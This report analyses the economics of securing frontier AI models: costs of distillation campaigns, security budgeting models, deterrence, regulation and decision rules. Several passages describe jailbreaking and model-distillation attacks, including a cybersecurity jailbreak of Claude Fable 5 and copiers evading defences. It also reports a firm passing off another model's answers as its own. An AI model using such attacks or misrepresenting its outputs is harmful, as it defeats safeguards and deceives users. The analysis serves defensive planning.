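| Campaign | Exchanges | Estimated bill |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers, disclosed in February 2026 | 16 million | $3.2 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | $30 million |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | $4.6 million |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | $2.4 million |
| Zhipu, June and July | 3.4 million | $0.7 million |

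Some copiers may recover part of the cost of copying a model from their customers. According to Infobae, Anthropic said that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own model's. If those customers were paying Moonshot, their payments offset some of the cost of the copying.

When a copier pays by ordinary means, its payments are revenue for the developer it copies. The developer loses money later, when a cheaper rival takes its customers. Higher prices are therefore a poor defence. If copying saved a rival $200 million in research and training, the February bill would have to rise more than sixtyfold to cancel the saving, and ordinary customers would leave long before that.

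### RAND's model of falling costs

The cost of acquiring a given AI capability tends to fall over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, RAND, August 2026) models each actor as comparing the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, reproducing it gets cheaper as chips improve, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, even if none of them values it more than before.

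Governments will tolerate access for only some of these actors. Stopping the rest takes more work as their number grows. That work may eventually exceed what the authorities can sustain, so controls can weaken even if the rules don't change.

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability costs $64 million to acquire, ten actors consider it worth that much, and the cost halves every year. If the number of interested actors doubles each time the cost halves, then after five years the capability costs $2 million and 320 actors consider it worth the price.

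A control that multiplies the cost by m delays this growth by h × log₂ m, where h is the time the cost takes to halve. In the example, quadrupling the cost delays the growth by two years. If costs halved every eight months, matching the past pace of improvement in AI methods, quadrupling the cost would delay the growth by 16 months, and a tenfold increase would delay it by about 27 months.

Sytsma recommends extending this time with enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. If watching each actor costs $1 million a year, the total in the example grows from $10 million to $320 million a year. With shared detection software that costs $20 million a year plus $100,000 per actor, it grows only from $21 million to $52 million. Sytsma would use the extra time to build defences further along the path to harm, especially around what an attacker needs besides the model. For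 a biological weapon, that could mean laboratory materials and equipment, which may stay scarce after the AI capability has become common.

### States and other attackers who ignore the price

Higher costs deter only actors who are close to deciding against the attack. RAND's scale gives a top-priority state operation a budget of up to $1 billion, so the difference between $58 and $14,200 would matter little to it, as would a $30 million copying bill. Other attackers pay nothing because they steal access. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks.

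Cost can still influence which target a rich attacker chooses. Infobae reported that Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, but switched to the older Opus 4.6 after finding Fable's defences harder to beat. Fable's stronger safeguards protected its most valuable abilities but did not stop Zhipu from copying the older model.

Against a state or a large company, a more useful measure is how much the attacker gets before the developer cuts it off. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. If Anthropic had closed each account after 100 exchanges, the copiers would have needed 160,000 accounts for the same total. At $50 each, those would cost $8 million. A state can afford that, but it would also need many more identities and payment methods, and every new account would give the developer another chance to spot the pattern. But a simple limit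 on volume would shut out honest customers who use Claude heavily for programming, so the developer has to look for coordinated behaviour across accounts.

It also has to act quickly. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### When one success is enough

An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it or sell it. If finding it costs F, each use costs c, and it works n times before the developer fixes it, the average cost per use is F ÷ n + c. A jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find and works 10,000 times adds $1.42 to the cost of each use. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues treat a universal jailbreak as equivalent to removing a model's safeguards.

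Fixing jailbreaks faster can be as valuable as making them harder to find. Suppose people use this jailbreak 1,000 times a day. If the developer takes ten days to fix it, the cost of finding it is $1.42 per use. If the fix takes one day, the cost is $14.20 per use. Making the jailbreak ten times as expensive to find would have the same effect. Fixing it faster requires staff to review flagged conversations, so the safeguards budget should also include their cost.

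A jailbreak can be expensive for the developer even if it isn't universal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The restrictions lasted 18 days, the security company F5 reports. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that every deployed model has such weaknesses. The leaderboard's dollar measure covers only universal jailbreaks, so it would not count a narrow one.

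Withdrawing a model that earns $100 million a week in profit would cost the example developer about $257 million over 18 days, more than three times the yearly cost of its most efficient classifiers. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of tests. The classifier also disrupts some honest customers' work by flagging legitimate programming requests.

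## How much protection is worth buying

A developer that has priced its security measures must still decide how many to buy. The cheapest measures usually come first, and each later one costs more for a smaller reduction in risk. The standard economic model of this decision dates from 2002. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, argued that a company should spend no more than about 37 per cent of its expected loss on protection. That limit depends on conditions that a frontier developer may not meet.

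### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models one set of information, one kind of attack and one period. The breach probability v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, so a $20 billion loss with a 50 per cent chance of an attack gives an L of $10 billion. The expected loss before any new spending is v × L.

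The company then spends an amount z, and a function S(z,v) gives the breach probability that remains. The net benefit of the spending is

(v − S(z,v)) × L − z.

A company gains by spending more on security until an extra dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar. The net benefit is greatest at that point, because each dollar spent after it saves less than a dollar.

Gordon and Loeb put three conditions on S:

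- Information that nobody can breach stays safe whatever the company spends.
- If the company spends nothing, the breach probability stays at v.
- Every extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it, and enough money brings the probability as close to zero as the company likes.

Suppose that someone is certain to attack the example developer, with a 30 per cent chance of success, and that a successful attack would cause a $10 billion loss. That chance is far above the 2 per cent a year in the earlier example, and might fit a determined campaign by a state over several years. Suppose also that S = v ÷ (z/$100 million + 1), so the first $100 million spent on security halves the probability of success.

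| Spending | Breach probability left | Expected loss left | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30 per cent | $3,000 million | $3,000 million |
| $100 million | 15 per cent | $1,500 million | $1,600 million |
| $200 million | 10 per cent | $1,000 million | $1,200 million |
| $300 million | 7.5 per cent | $750 million | $1,050 million |
| $400 million | 6 per cent | $600 million | $1,000 million |
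| $448 million | 5.5 per cent | $547 million | $995 million |
| $500 million | 5 per cent | $500 million | $1,000 million |
| $1,100 million | 2.5 per cent | $250 million | $1,350 million |

The fourth $100 million saves $150 million and the fifth saves $100 million, so the best stopping point is partway through the fifth. For this S, the best amount to spend is $100 million × (√(vL/$100 million) − 1). With vL at $3 billion, that is $100 million × (√30 − 1), or about $448 million.

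The ceiling of 37 per cent would be about $1.1 billion. It is a poor target, since a developer that spent that much would be $355 million worse off than at the best level of spending. Smaller mistakes matter less, since spending half or twice the best amount raises the total cost by only 16 to 20 per cent.

The best level of protection still leaves a 5.5 per cent chance of theft. Beyond that level, another dollar spent on security would reduce the company's own expected loss by less than a dollar.

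### Where the 37 per cent comes from

The number is 1/e, where e is about 2.718, and it is easiest to derive when every extra dollar removes the same share, a, of the remaining probability. Then S = v × e^(−az), and the best spending is ln(avL) ÷ a. Dividing by vL and writing x for avL gives the best spending as a share of expected loss:

ln(x) ÷ x.

The share that the company should spend is largest when x equals e, where it is 1/e, or 36.8 per cent.

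Gordon and Loeb proved the ceiling for two families of S. One behaves like this exponential curve. The other is S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β, where α and β describe how productive the spending is. Its ceiling is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which approaches 1/e as β grows. The example developer's curve has a β of 1, so its ceiling is 25 per cent, or $750 million. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) reports that later proofs extended the 1/e limit to every "log-convex" S, meaning one where each extra dollar removes a constant or shrinking share of the remaining probability.

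The shape of the curve can matter more for the remaining risk than for the budget. If every $100 million, not just the first, halved the example developer's breach probability, the best budget would be $438 million, almost the same as before, but the remaining chance of theft would be 1.4 per cent instead of 5.5 per cent. A developer that has tested only its first $100 million of measures can't tell which curve applies.

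Gordon and Loeb also found that a company should sometimes spend nothing to protect its most exposed information. In their second family, protection becomes extremely expensive as v approaches 1. In one of their examples, where the potential loss is $400,000, the best amount to spend is zero when v is below about 10 per cent or above about 70 per cent. Some widely known algorithmic secrets may fall in the upper range, which would support Brundage's view that developers should concentrate on weights.

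### Measures that work only as a complete set

The 37 per cent ceiling does not hold for every S that meets the three conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considered threats that a company can remove completely for a fixed sum b. He used S = v × (1 − z/b)^k until spending reaches b. When k is just above 2, the best spending can approach 50 per cent of the expected loss. If removing the threat to the example developer would cost $3 billion, it should spend about $1.5 billion, which leaves a breach probability of 7.5 per cent.

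This S reaches exactly zero, which breaks the third condition, but Willemson showed that replacing the end of the curve restores the condition without changing the optimal level of spending. If the curvature of S can change suddenly, k can fall towards 1 and the share can rise towards 100 per cent. The company's net gain from spending that much is then small. With k at 1.1, the example developer could find it worthwhile to spend $2.36 billion to reduce its expected loss by $2.79 billion.

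Kjell Hausken had already published counterexamples that depart further from the original conditions. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) includes them in a review of the model's critics. In one type, the benefit of spending follows an S-shaped curve, so the first spending achieves little, the next achieves a lot, and the returns then fall. The best budget can then jump from nothing to a large sum when the vulnerability rises slightly, and it can exceed 37 per cent of the expected loss.

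Protection against a capable state probably reduces the expected loss very little until nearly all of it is in place. Suppose an attacker can reach the example developer's weights by any of five routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, and will try only the easiest. Closing a route costs $300 million. If the developer spends $1.2 billion to close four routes, the chance of theft is still 30 per cent, because the attacker uses the fifth. Closing the fifth as well reduces the chance to, say, 2 per cent and the expected loss from $3 billion to $200 million. The full set costs $1.5 billion, so it is well worth buying. A manager who approved each measure only if it reduced the expected loss by more than its cost would reject the first one, because closing a single route leaves the risk unchanged.

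Gordon and Loeb allowed for part of this problem. They noted that if a company must pay a fixed cost F before any protection works, the best total spending, as a share of expected loss, rises by F/vL. If the example developer needed a $500 million secure building before its other measures had any effect, the best total would rise from $448 million to $948 million. The building would still be worth paying for, because the other measures save about $2 billion more than they cost. If the building cost more than about $2 billion, the best choice would be to spend nothing.

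For a developer considering SL4 or SL5, pricing whole packages of measures is therefore safer than adding measures one at a time. The comparison should include every package that could stop the attacker in the scenario, and the option of accepting the risk.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the attacker does not adapt to the defence. Ebel and Mitra added an attacker who does, using a simplified version of a weapons model from RAND's work around 1951. The defender moves first, and the attacker sees how strong the defence is before choosing how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, then y independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − s)^y. The attacker keeps trying as long as another attempt adds more expected gain than it costs.

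An attacker who would gain G from success and pays c per attempt gives up once s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), which is roughly c/G. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach that point the "price of deterrence".

Suppose that stealing the example developer's model is worth $1 billion to an attacker and that each attempt costs $10 million, the upper limit for an OC4 operation. With the $448 million defence, each attempt has a 5.5 per cent chance of success. The attacker does best by making about 31 attempts, which together give an 82 per cent chance of theft. As the developer spends more, the number of attempts rises to about 37 at $1 billion, then falls, and at $2.9 billion the attacker no longer tries. In this example $2.9 billion is also the developer's best budget, more than six times the original $448 million and well above the $1.1 billion ceiling.

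The result depends heavily on the attacker's gain. If the model were worth more than about $3.3 billion to the attacker, deterrence would cost the developer almost as much as the theft, and the best budget would drop to zero. A state that wants the model for military reasons could easily value it above that threshold. Ebel and Mitra found similarly sharp jumps when they varied the system's initial vulnerability.

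This result does not justify a security budget of zero. In the model, attempts are independent and nobody catches the attacker, but a real security team can learn from a failed attempt and block the next one. Raising the attacker's cost to $20 million per attempt would also cut the price of deterrence from $2.9 billion to $1.4 billion. A developer facing a persistent state attacker should therefore spend part of its budget on detection and response, which can end a campaign early even if they do little to stop the first attempt.

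### Losses that last, and losses too large for the model

The one-period model also treats security as used up at once, although buildings, software and training last for years. In the version by Krutilla and colleagues, the company owns a stock of security assets that loses a fraction δ of its value each year, and each dollar tied up in the stock costs r dollars a year. To be worth buying, an extra dollar of assets then has to save r + δ dollars a year instead of a whole dollar.

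If the $3 billion expected loss recurred every year, with r at 10 per cent and δ at 30 per cent, the example developer should hold about $766 million of security assets. Keeping them up to date would cost about $230 million a year. The developer would hold more security assets than in the one-period answer, but spend less each year after the initial purchase. This advantage shrinks if attackers improve so fast that defences become obsolete within a year or two, since δ is then close to 1.

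Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company cares only about its average loss, so a certain loss of $300 million is as bad as a 3 per cent chance of losing $10 billion. They thought this reasonable for most security decisions, but excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. A company should spend more than their formula suggests if a theft could bankrupt it. Governments increasingly treat frontier models as national assets, so a top developer's weights are close to the cases Gordon and Loeb excluded.

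### Too few thefts to estimate a probability

Even a perfect formula needs values for v, L and S, and a frontier developer can't measure any of them well. Gordon and Loeb said there was no simple way to determine the probabilities, even for ordinary companies with long records of break-ins. So few thefts of frontier models are known that they could be used to justify very different security budgets.

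If five developers had operated for four years without a known theft, the rule of three would put each developer's yearly probability of theft below 3 ÷ 20, or 15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The example developer's best budget is $287 million at a probability of 15 per cent and zero at 1 per cent or less. The real record is even less informative, because a competent spy might leave no trace and attackers in 2026 have better tools than those of 2022.

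The cost of reducing the probability is equally uncertain. If halving the 30 per cent probability took $300 million instead of $100 million, the best budget would rise from $448 million to $649 million. A cost of $1 billion would raise the best budget to $732 million, but a cost of $3 billion would reduce it to zero. Higher security costs therefore justify a larger budget up to a point, but if they are high enough, the best choice is to spend nothing.

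"Cybersecurity Budgeting: A Cyber Risk Perspective", a 2026 paper by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, presents the current version of the model. According to the University of Maryland Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), the paper keeps the 37 per cent benchmark but says that the best amount "generally" should not exceed it. The paper also lists eight difficulties in setting a security budget, including extreme uncertainty about breach probabilities and the rapid growth of attackers' skill. Two others are that the savings from prevented attacks are invisible and that the finance chief often controls the money while the security chief is responsible for the result.

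The three authors would handle a changing threat by updating the inputs as new information arrives. If better AI tools doubled the example developer's v from 30 to 60 per cent, the best budget would rise from $448 million to $675 million. Such updates fit well with the quarterly scenario reviews described earlier. But an updated estimate can still be inaccurate, and a developer with no defensible starting estimate needs a method that doesn't require one.

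### Break-even analysis

A security measure breaks even when the resulting reduction in the probability of theft equals the measure's cost divided by the loss it would help prevent. If the example developer spends $1 billion to protect against a $10 billion loss, the spending is worthwhile if it cuts the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

People only have to judge whether a reduction that large is plausible, not estimate the exact probability of theft, and in some cases the answer is clear. A $1 billion package has to cut the chance of theft by at least 10 percentage points to pay for itself, which is impossible if the chance was below 10 per cent to begin with. If the package would halve the risk, the chance has to start at 20 per cent or more.

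The same calculation works for several costs from earlier sections:

| Measure | Cost | Reduction needed | Starting probability needed if the measure halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people to check access requests | $50 million a year | 0.5 points | 1 per cent |
| Secure buildings for a tenth of computing | $120 million a year | 1.2 points | 2.4 per cent |
| Two extra weeks of delay for security work | $279 million | 2.8 points | 5.6 per cent |
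| Secure buildings for all computing | $1.2 billion a year | 12 points | 24 per cent |

If the yearly chance of theft is 2 per cent, only the access checks would pay for themselves, and even they would not if they also left computing idle for a week.

The cost and the risk reduction should also cover the same period. If the $1 billion package lasts five years, the 10-point reduction is spread over all five, or roughly 2 points a year. Comparing the full cost with a single year's reduction would make each point look five times as expensive as it is.

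The size of the loss is often as uncertain as the probability, so it helps to calculate the break-even point for several losses. The $1 billion package breaks even if it lowers the probability of theft by 20 percentage points when a theft would cost $5 billion, or by 2 points when it would cost $50 billion. The decision is easy if experts agree that the actual reduction is well above or well below this range. If they disagree about which side it falls on, the developer needs a decision rule that doesn't depend on agreed probabilities.

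Break-even analysis can't find the best budget or rank two packages that both pay for themselves. It also becomes less useful when the possible loss is enormous. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per head. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce catastrophic AI risk was justified, even with no weight on future generations.

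Those figures cover all work on catastrophic AI risk, of which security is only a part. At the same values, a single measure would have to reduce the risk only very slightly to justify its cost. If each of about 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that everyone dies would be worth $3.4 billion. No one can tell whether a secure server hall reduces that chance by one in a million or one in a billion, so for reductions this small the calculation can justify almost any budget.

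### Why developers may spend too little

The best security budget for a company can be well below the best one for society. If a thief uses a stolen model for cyberattacks or weapons work, most of the harm falls on people who have no contract with the developer, an effect economists call an externality. The Council of Economic Advisers' 2018 report *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* concluded that externalities can lead rational private companies to invest too little in cybersecurity. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in wartime. The weakness would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little financial reason to look for it.

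Suppose a theft from the example developer would cause $30 billion of harm to others on top of the developer's own $10 billion loss. In the Gordon-Loeb model, counting all $40 billion raises the best level of security spending from $448 million to $995 million and halves the remaining chance of theft to 2.7 per cent. A developer that considered only its own loss would therefore spend $547 million too little.

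Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues later revised the model to include harm to others, as Krutilla and colleagues describe. In this version, the best spending for society can exceed the company's entire expected loss once the harm to others is at least 172 per cent of the company's own loss. This follows from the original ceiling. If the harm to others is h times the company's loss, the ceiling becomes (1 + h)/e of the company's expected loss, which passes 100 per cent when h reaches e − 1, or about 1.72. In the example, h is 3.

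Competition widens the gap. Companies that invest heavily in reducing risk, for instance by delaying a release for more testing, may lose ground to faster rivals, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose two developers each consider a $450 million security programme that would reduce their own expected loss by $600 million. If only one adopts it, its releases slow down and it loses $300 million of business to the other.

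| | The other adopts the programme | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Gain $150 million | Lose $150 million |
| Don't adopt | Gain $300 million | No change |

Each company does better by not adopting the programme, whatever the other does, so neither adopts it and both miss a gain of $150 million. In this example, the programme would be worthwhile even without counting harm to others. A rule binding both companies would leave both better off.

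Security is also hard to see from outside, so a developer that invests in it may get little credit. Customers can test how well a model writes code, but not whether its weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service. Published plans are hard to compare. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), found that leading companies used different security standards, methods of assessing their models and thresholds for adding protection. Customers who can't tell a secure developer from an insecure one won't pay more for the secure one. Full disclosure could help attackers, so the solution probably requires an inspector who sees the details and publishes only a verdict.

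### The objection that firms protect their own property

Developers have good reason to guard their models without being told to, because a theft could give a competitor years of their work. IFP accepts this, as do Mitch and colleagues. According to the RAND study, several leading companies have also published security commitments, and many have the money and expertise to carry them out. Anthropic decided to delay a training run partly to protect its weights, which is further evidence that private incentives are real.

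The objection shows that developers will spend something on security, and for some threats that may be enough. The developer bears much of the loss from distillation or industrial espionage, but a much smaller share if a criminal group uses stolen weights to attack hospitals. The developer's incentive to protect its secrets also weakens as they lose their value. To the company, a method that competitors will discover within six months is worth protecting for only that long, but a dangerous model can remain dangerous for longer.

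Developers' stated plans have sometimes been modest. When IFP published its proposal, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. The December 2026 assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic were about one level higher, so spending has probably risen. Mitch and colleagues report that former employees of frontier developers described a lax approach to safety and security and attributed it to a wish not to slow down.

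A company that falls short of SL5 isn't necessarily spending too little on security. Reaching SL5 might cost more than it is worth, even to society, or might not yet be technically possible. But the argument that companies underspend is based on the mismatch between who pays for security and who suffers from a theft, and most of that mismatch remains even if SL5 is too expensive or unachievable.

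### Rules from other industries

Rules in several US industries already make companies spend more on security than they otherwise might. Mitch and colleagues studied such rules for nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health records, payment cards and government contractors, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The bodies that created these rules believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection, and they used rewards and penalties to change what was profitable for each company.

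Effective regimes had four parts: an organisation with the authority and skill to run them, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. When one part was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps.

Verification matters because the penalty needed to enforce a standard rises as inspectors catch fewer violations. Suppose a standard would cost the example developer $1 billion and reduce its own expected loss by $400 million, so that complying leaves it $600 million worse off. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed $1.2 billion to make compliance the cheaper choice. If they catch only a tenth, it has to exceed $6 billion, and few regulators would impose a fine that large.

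Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches for frontier AI. The ratings are their judgements. The last column has been reworded so that "high" means a heavy burden.

| Approach | What would change the developer's calculation | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Inspections, rising fines and suspension of operations | High | High | High |
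| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Government business, which the developer can lose | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Reputation and the threat of losing the certificate | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Market forces, shared intelligence and expert assistance | Low | Low | Low |

Government standards would need a new law but would cover every developer of high-risk models, so they come closest to solving the two-company problem above. Authorisation works only for companies that want federal customers, and in the penalty example that business would have to be worth more than $600 million to the developer. Certification would let customers compare developers, though an industry body might keep its requirements easy in order to attract members.

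Stricter rules have drawbacks that the four regimes' ratings only partly reflect. Large developers can afford a $1 billion requirement more easily than small ones, so a uniform rule might reduce competition. It could also slow American companies while Chinese rivals faced no equivalent rule. The RAND study recommends matching the requirements to each developer's risk and resources, and consulting companies while drafting them.

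Mitch and colleagues think government-led rules and strict standards may be warranted if frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm to society, but lighter arrangements may be enough if the danger is smaller. Nuclear regulators could point to the physical consequences of a failure at a plant, but AI regulators have little precedent showing how a company's security lapse could cause harm on that scale.

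## Choosing a plan across scenarios, and when to commit

Experts who agree on what security costs can still disagree about who will attack. A developer may then have several adversary scenarios and a few plans it could afford, with no accepted probability for any scenario. It can still compare the plans, but the best-known rules for doing so can produce different budgets from the same figures.

The table compares three invented plans for the example developer: light ($0.2 billion), medium ($1 billion) and heavy ($4 billion). The scenarios differ in the strongest attacker the developer will face while the plan lasts, which is either criminals, a state, or a state with much better AI than attackers have today. Each cell gives the chance of theft, then the plan's price plus the expected loss, assuming a theft would cost $10 billion.

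| Plan | Criminals | A state | A state with much better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, $0.2 billion | 5 per cent: $0.70 billion | 50 per cent: $5.20 billion | 90 per cent: $9.20 billion |
| Medium, $1 billion | 1 per cent: $1.10 billion | 25 per cent: $3.50 billion | 60 per cent: $7.00 billion |
| Heavy, $4 billion | 0.5 per cent: $4.05 billion | 5 per cent: $4.50 billion | 15 per cent: $5.50 billion |

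Each plan is cheapest in one scenario, so the developer can't settle the matter by looking for a plan that is best everywhere.

### Expected cost, worst case and regret

The rule of lowest expected cost gives each scenario a weight and picks the plan with the lowest weighted average cost. Savage (1972, first published in 1954) made the classic case for using it without any record of past frequencies in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He treated probability as a personal degree of belief and argued that anyone whose choices meet a few conditions of consistency acts as if they were averaging over such beliefs. If the developer's managers give criminals a weight of 60 per cent, a state 30 per cent and a state with much better AI 10 per cent, the medium plan has an expected cost of 0.6 × $1.1 billion + 0.3 × $3.5 billion + 0.1 × $7 billion, or $2.41 billion, compared with $2.90 billion for the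 light plan and $4.33 billion for the heavy plan.

Around 1940 the statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule that needs no weights. The developer finds each plan's highest cost across the scenarios, then picks the plan with the lowest such cost. Here that is the heavy plan, which costs at most $5.5 billion in any scenario.

Minimax regret, usually credited to Savage, compares plans by their regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a scenario than the cheapest plan for that scenario. To build the regret table, the developer subtracts the lowest cost in each scenario's column from every cost in that column. It then chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

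| Plan | Expected cost | Highest cost | Regret: criminals | Regret: a state | Regret: a state with much better AI | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $2.90 billion | $9.20 billion | $0 | $1.70 billion | $3.70 billion | $3.70 billion |
| Medium | $2.41 billion | $7.00 billion | $0.40 billion | $0 | $1.50 billion | $1.50 billion |
| Heavy | $4.33 billion | $5.50 billion | $3.35 billion | $1.00 billion | $0 | $3.35 billion |

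The medium plan is best on regret as well as on expected cost. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the regret rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision afterwards. A security chief who has to explain a theft to the board is in much the same position.

By 1971, Savage had turned against rules of this kind. In a preface written that year, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day and defended personal probability as the best foundation yet known. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared the competing rules by the axioms they satisfy. No rule came out best, because every standard rule for choosing without probabilities breaks at least one condition that looks reasonable on its own.

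### What each rule hides

The medium plan's expected cost of $2.41 billion is an average of two outcomes. The developer pays $1 billion if nobody steals the model and $11 billion if somebody does. At these weights, the chance of theft is 14 per cent under the medium plan and 3 per cent under the heavy plan. That difference matters to a company that an $11 billion loss would bankrupt, but the expected cost does not show it.

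The average cost of each plan also depends on the managers' weights, but the choice of plan is not very sensitive to them. With equal weights, the medium plan is still cheapest, at $3.87 billion. The heavy plan becomes cheaper than the medium plan only if the state with much better AI gets a weight above 40 per cent, and the light plan does so only if criminals get more than about 81 per cent.

The size of the loss matters more. Company budgets tend to leave out harm to other people. If including it triples the loss to $30 billion, the heavy plan has the lowest expected cost, at $4.99 billion, against $5.23 billion for the medium plan and $8.30 billion for the light one. The heavy plan becomes the cheapest in expectation at a loss of about $28 billion. At $30 billion it also has the lowest worst-case cost ($8.5 billion) and the lowest maximum regret ($2.85 billion), so all three rules favor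 it. In this example, deciding whose losses to count matters more than choosing a rule.

Wald's rule has a different flaw. The state with much better AI is the most expensive scenario for every plan, so the rule ignores the other two columns. It would select the heavy plan even if that scenario had a one in a million chance. The result also depends on which disasters are included. Adding a military takeover of the data centre changes the worst cases to $10.2 billion, $11 billion and $14 billion. Every plan fails in a takeover, so the rule now selects the light plan, which wastes the least money.

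The $5.5 billion "worst case" is an average over a 15 per cent chance of theft and an 85 per cent chance of none. If plans are judged by their worst possible outcome instead, every plan ends in a theft, and the light plan again ranks first because it costs the least. A board that asks for protection against the worst case should therefore be asked whether it means the worst average or the worst outcome.

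The military takeover doesn't change the choice under the regret rule, because the medium plan's highest regret stays at $1.5 billion. The rule's weakness is that the ranking of two plans can depend on a third that nobody chooses. For example, a government might offer the developer a facility for $4.5 billion that makes theft impossible, with a refund of $1.1 billion if the state with much better AI turns up. The offer sets a new lowest cost of $3.4 billion in that scenario, which raises the medium plan's highest regret to $3.6 billion. The offer's own highest regret is $3.8 billion, so the developer turns it down. But the heavy plan, whose highest regret is still $3.35 billion, now beats the medium one. Anyone who prepares the list of plans for a board can influence the choice this way, deliberately or not.

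### Robust decision making

The three rules take the table as given. Robust decision making starts from the suspicion that the table is wrong. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set the method out for RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book about policy problems that run for decades. It has four elements:

- Analysts consider a large and varied set of plausible futures instead of a handful.
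- They look for a plan that does well enough across most of those futures, even if it is the best in none of them.
- They favour plans designed to change as new information arrives.
- They work back and forth with a computer, which searches for futures in which the favoured plan fails.

*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the method as using computation to stress-test strategies rather than to make better predictions. The useful results are the plausible futures in which a plan does badly, because people can then change the plan or decide to accept the risk.

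A small version of this can be done by hand for the medium plan. At the original weights, it is the cheapest plan for any loss between about $6 billion and $28 billion. It fails if harm to others counts in full, if the state with much better AI becomes likely enough, or if the plan works less well than its designers think. For example, if the chance of theft by a state were 42 per cent under this plan instead of 25, its expected cost would be $2.92 billion and the light plan would be slightly cheaper. A full analysis would vary all of these together, over thousands of combinations, and would probably reveal failures that changing one number at a time would miss.

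RAND's 2003 book criticizes planning with only a few scenarios, which is what the three-column table does. The choice of scenarios is ultimately arbitrary, and people are drawn to stories about a single dramatic event over those in which small changes add up. For a developer, the dramatic event is the theft of the model weights in one night. A scenario in which departing employees each take one method with them is less dramatic and so easier to leave out.

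The method's drawback is that it doesn't produce a number. Somebody still has to decide what "well enough" means and which futures are plausible, and an analyst who wants a particular answer can get it by adjusting either. But the method does help the developer decide when to commit. If the medium plan fails mainly when attackers get much better AI, the developer doesn't have to choose today between the medium plan and the heavy one. It can buy the medium plan, watch for the conditions that would make it fail, and make sure it can move quickly when they appear.

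### The case for waiting

An option is a preparation paid for now that allows, but does not require, a larger step later. Sometimes a company has an option for free because it can delay a purchase. Economists call this a deferment option. It is worth most when the payoff is uncertain and the company can't recover the money once it is spent.

Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied the idea to security in 2003. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) rework the 2003 example in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*. A company can hire security consultants for the rest of the year at a nonrefundable price of $1 million, no matter when they start. The consultants will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal odds, and after one month the company will know which.

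If the company hires the consultants at once, it expects to save 12 × $120,000, or $1.44 million, for a net gain of $440,000. If it waits a month, it hires them only if it learns that they would prevent $200,000 of losses a month. It then has an even chance of gaining 11 × $200,000 − $1 million, or $1.2 million, which is worth $600,000 on average. Waiting is better by $160,000. The company gives up an even chance of preventing $200,000 of losses in the first month, but avoids an even chance of losing $520,000 on consultants it didn't need.

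Better information reduces the value of waiting. Suppose breach details shared among companies in the same industry let the company guess which figure is true with 85 per cent accuracy. It can then hire at once on a good sign and wait on a bad one, which raises its expected gain to $646,000. Hiring at once on a good sign pays if the accuracy is above 72 per cent.

Gordon (2007), in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, told a committee of the US Congress that it is often best to defer some security spending because the benefits are so hard to estimate. Companies seem to behave this way. After the American retailer Target discovered a major breach in December 2013, it said it would speed up an investment of about $100 million in chip-enabled payment cards and card readers that it had planned before the breach.

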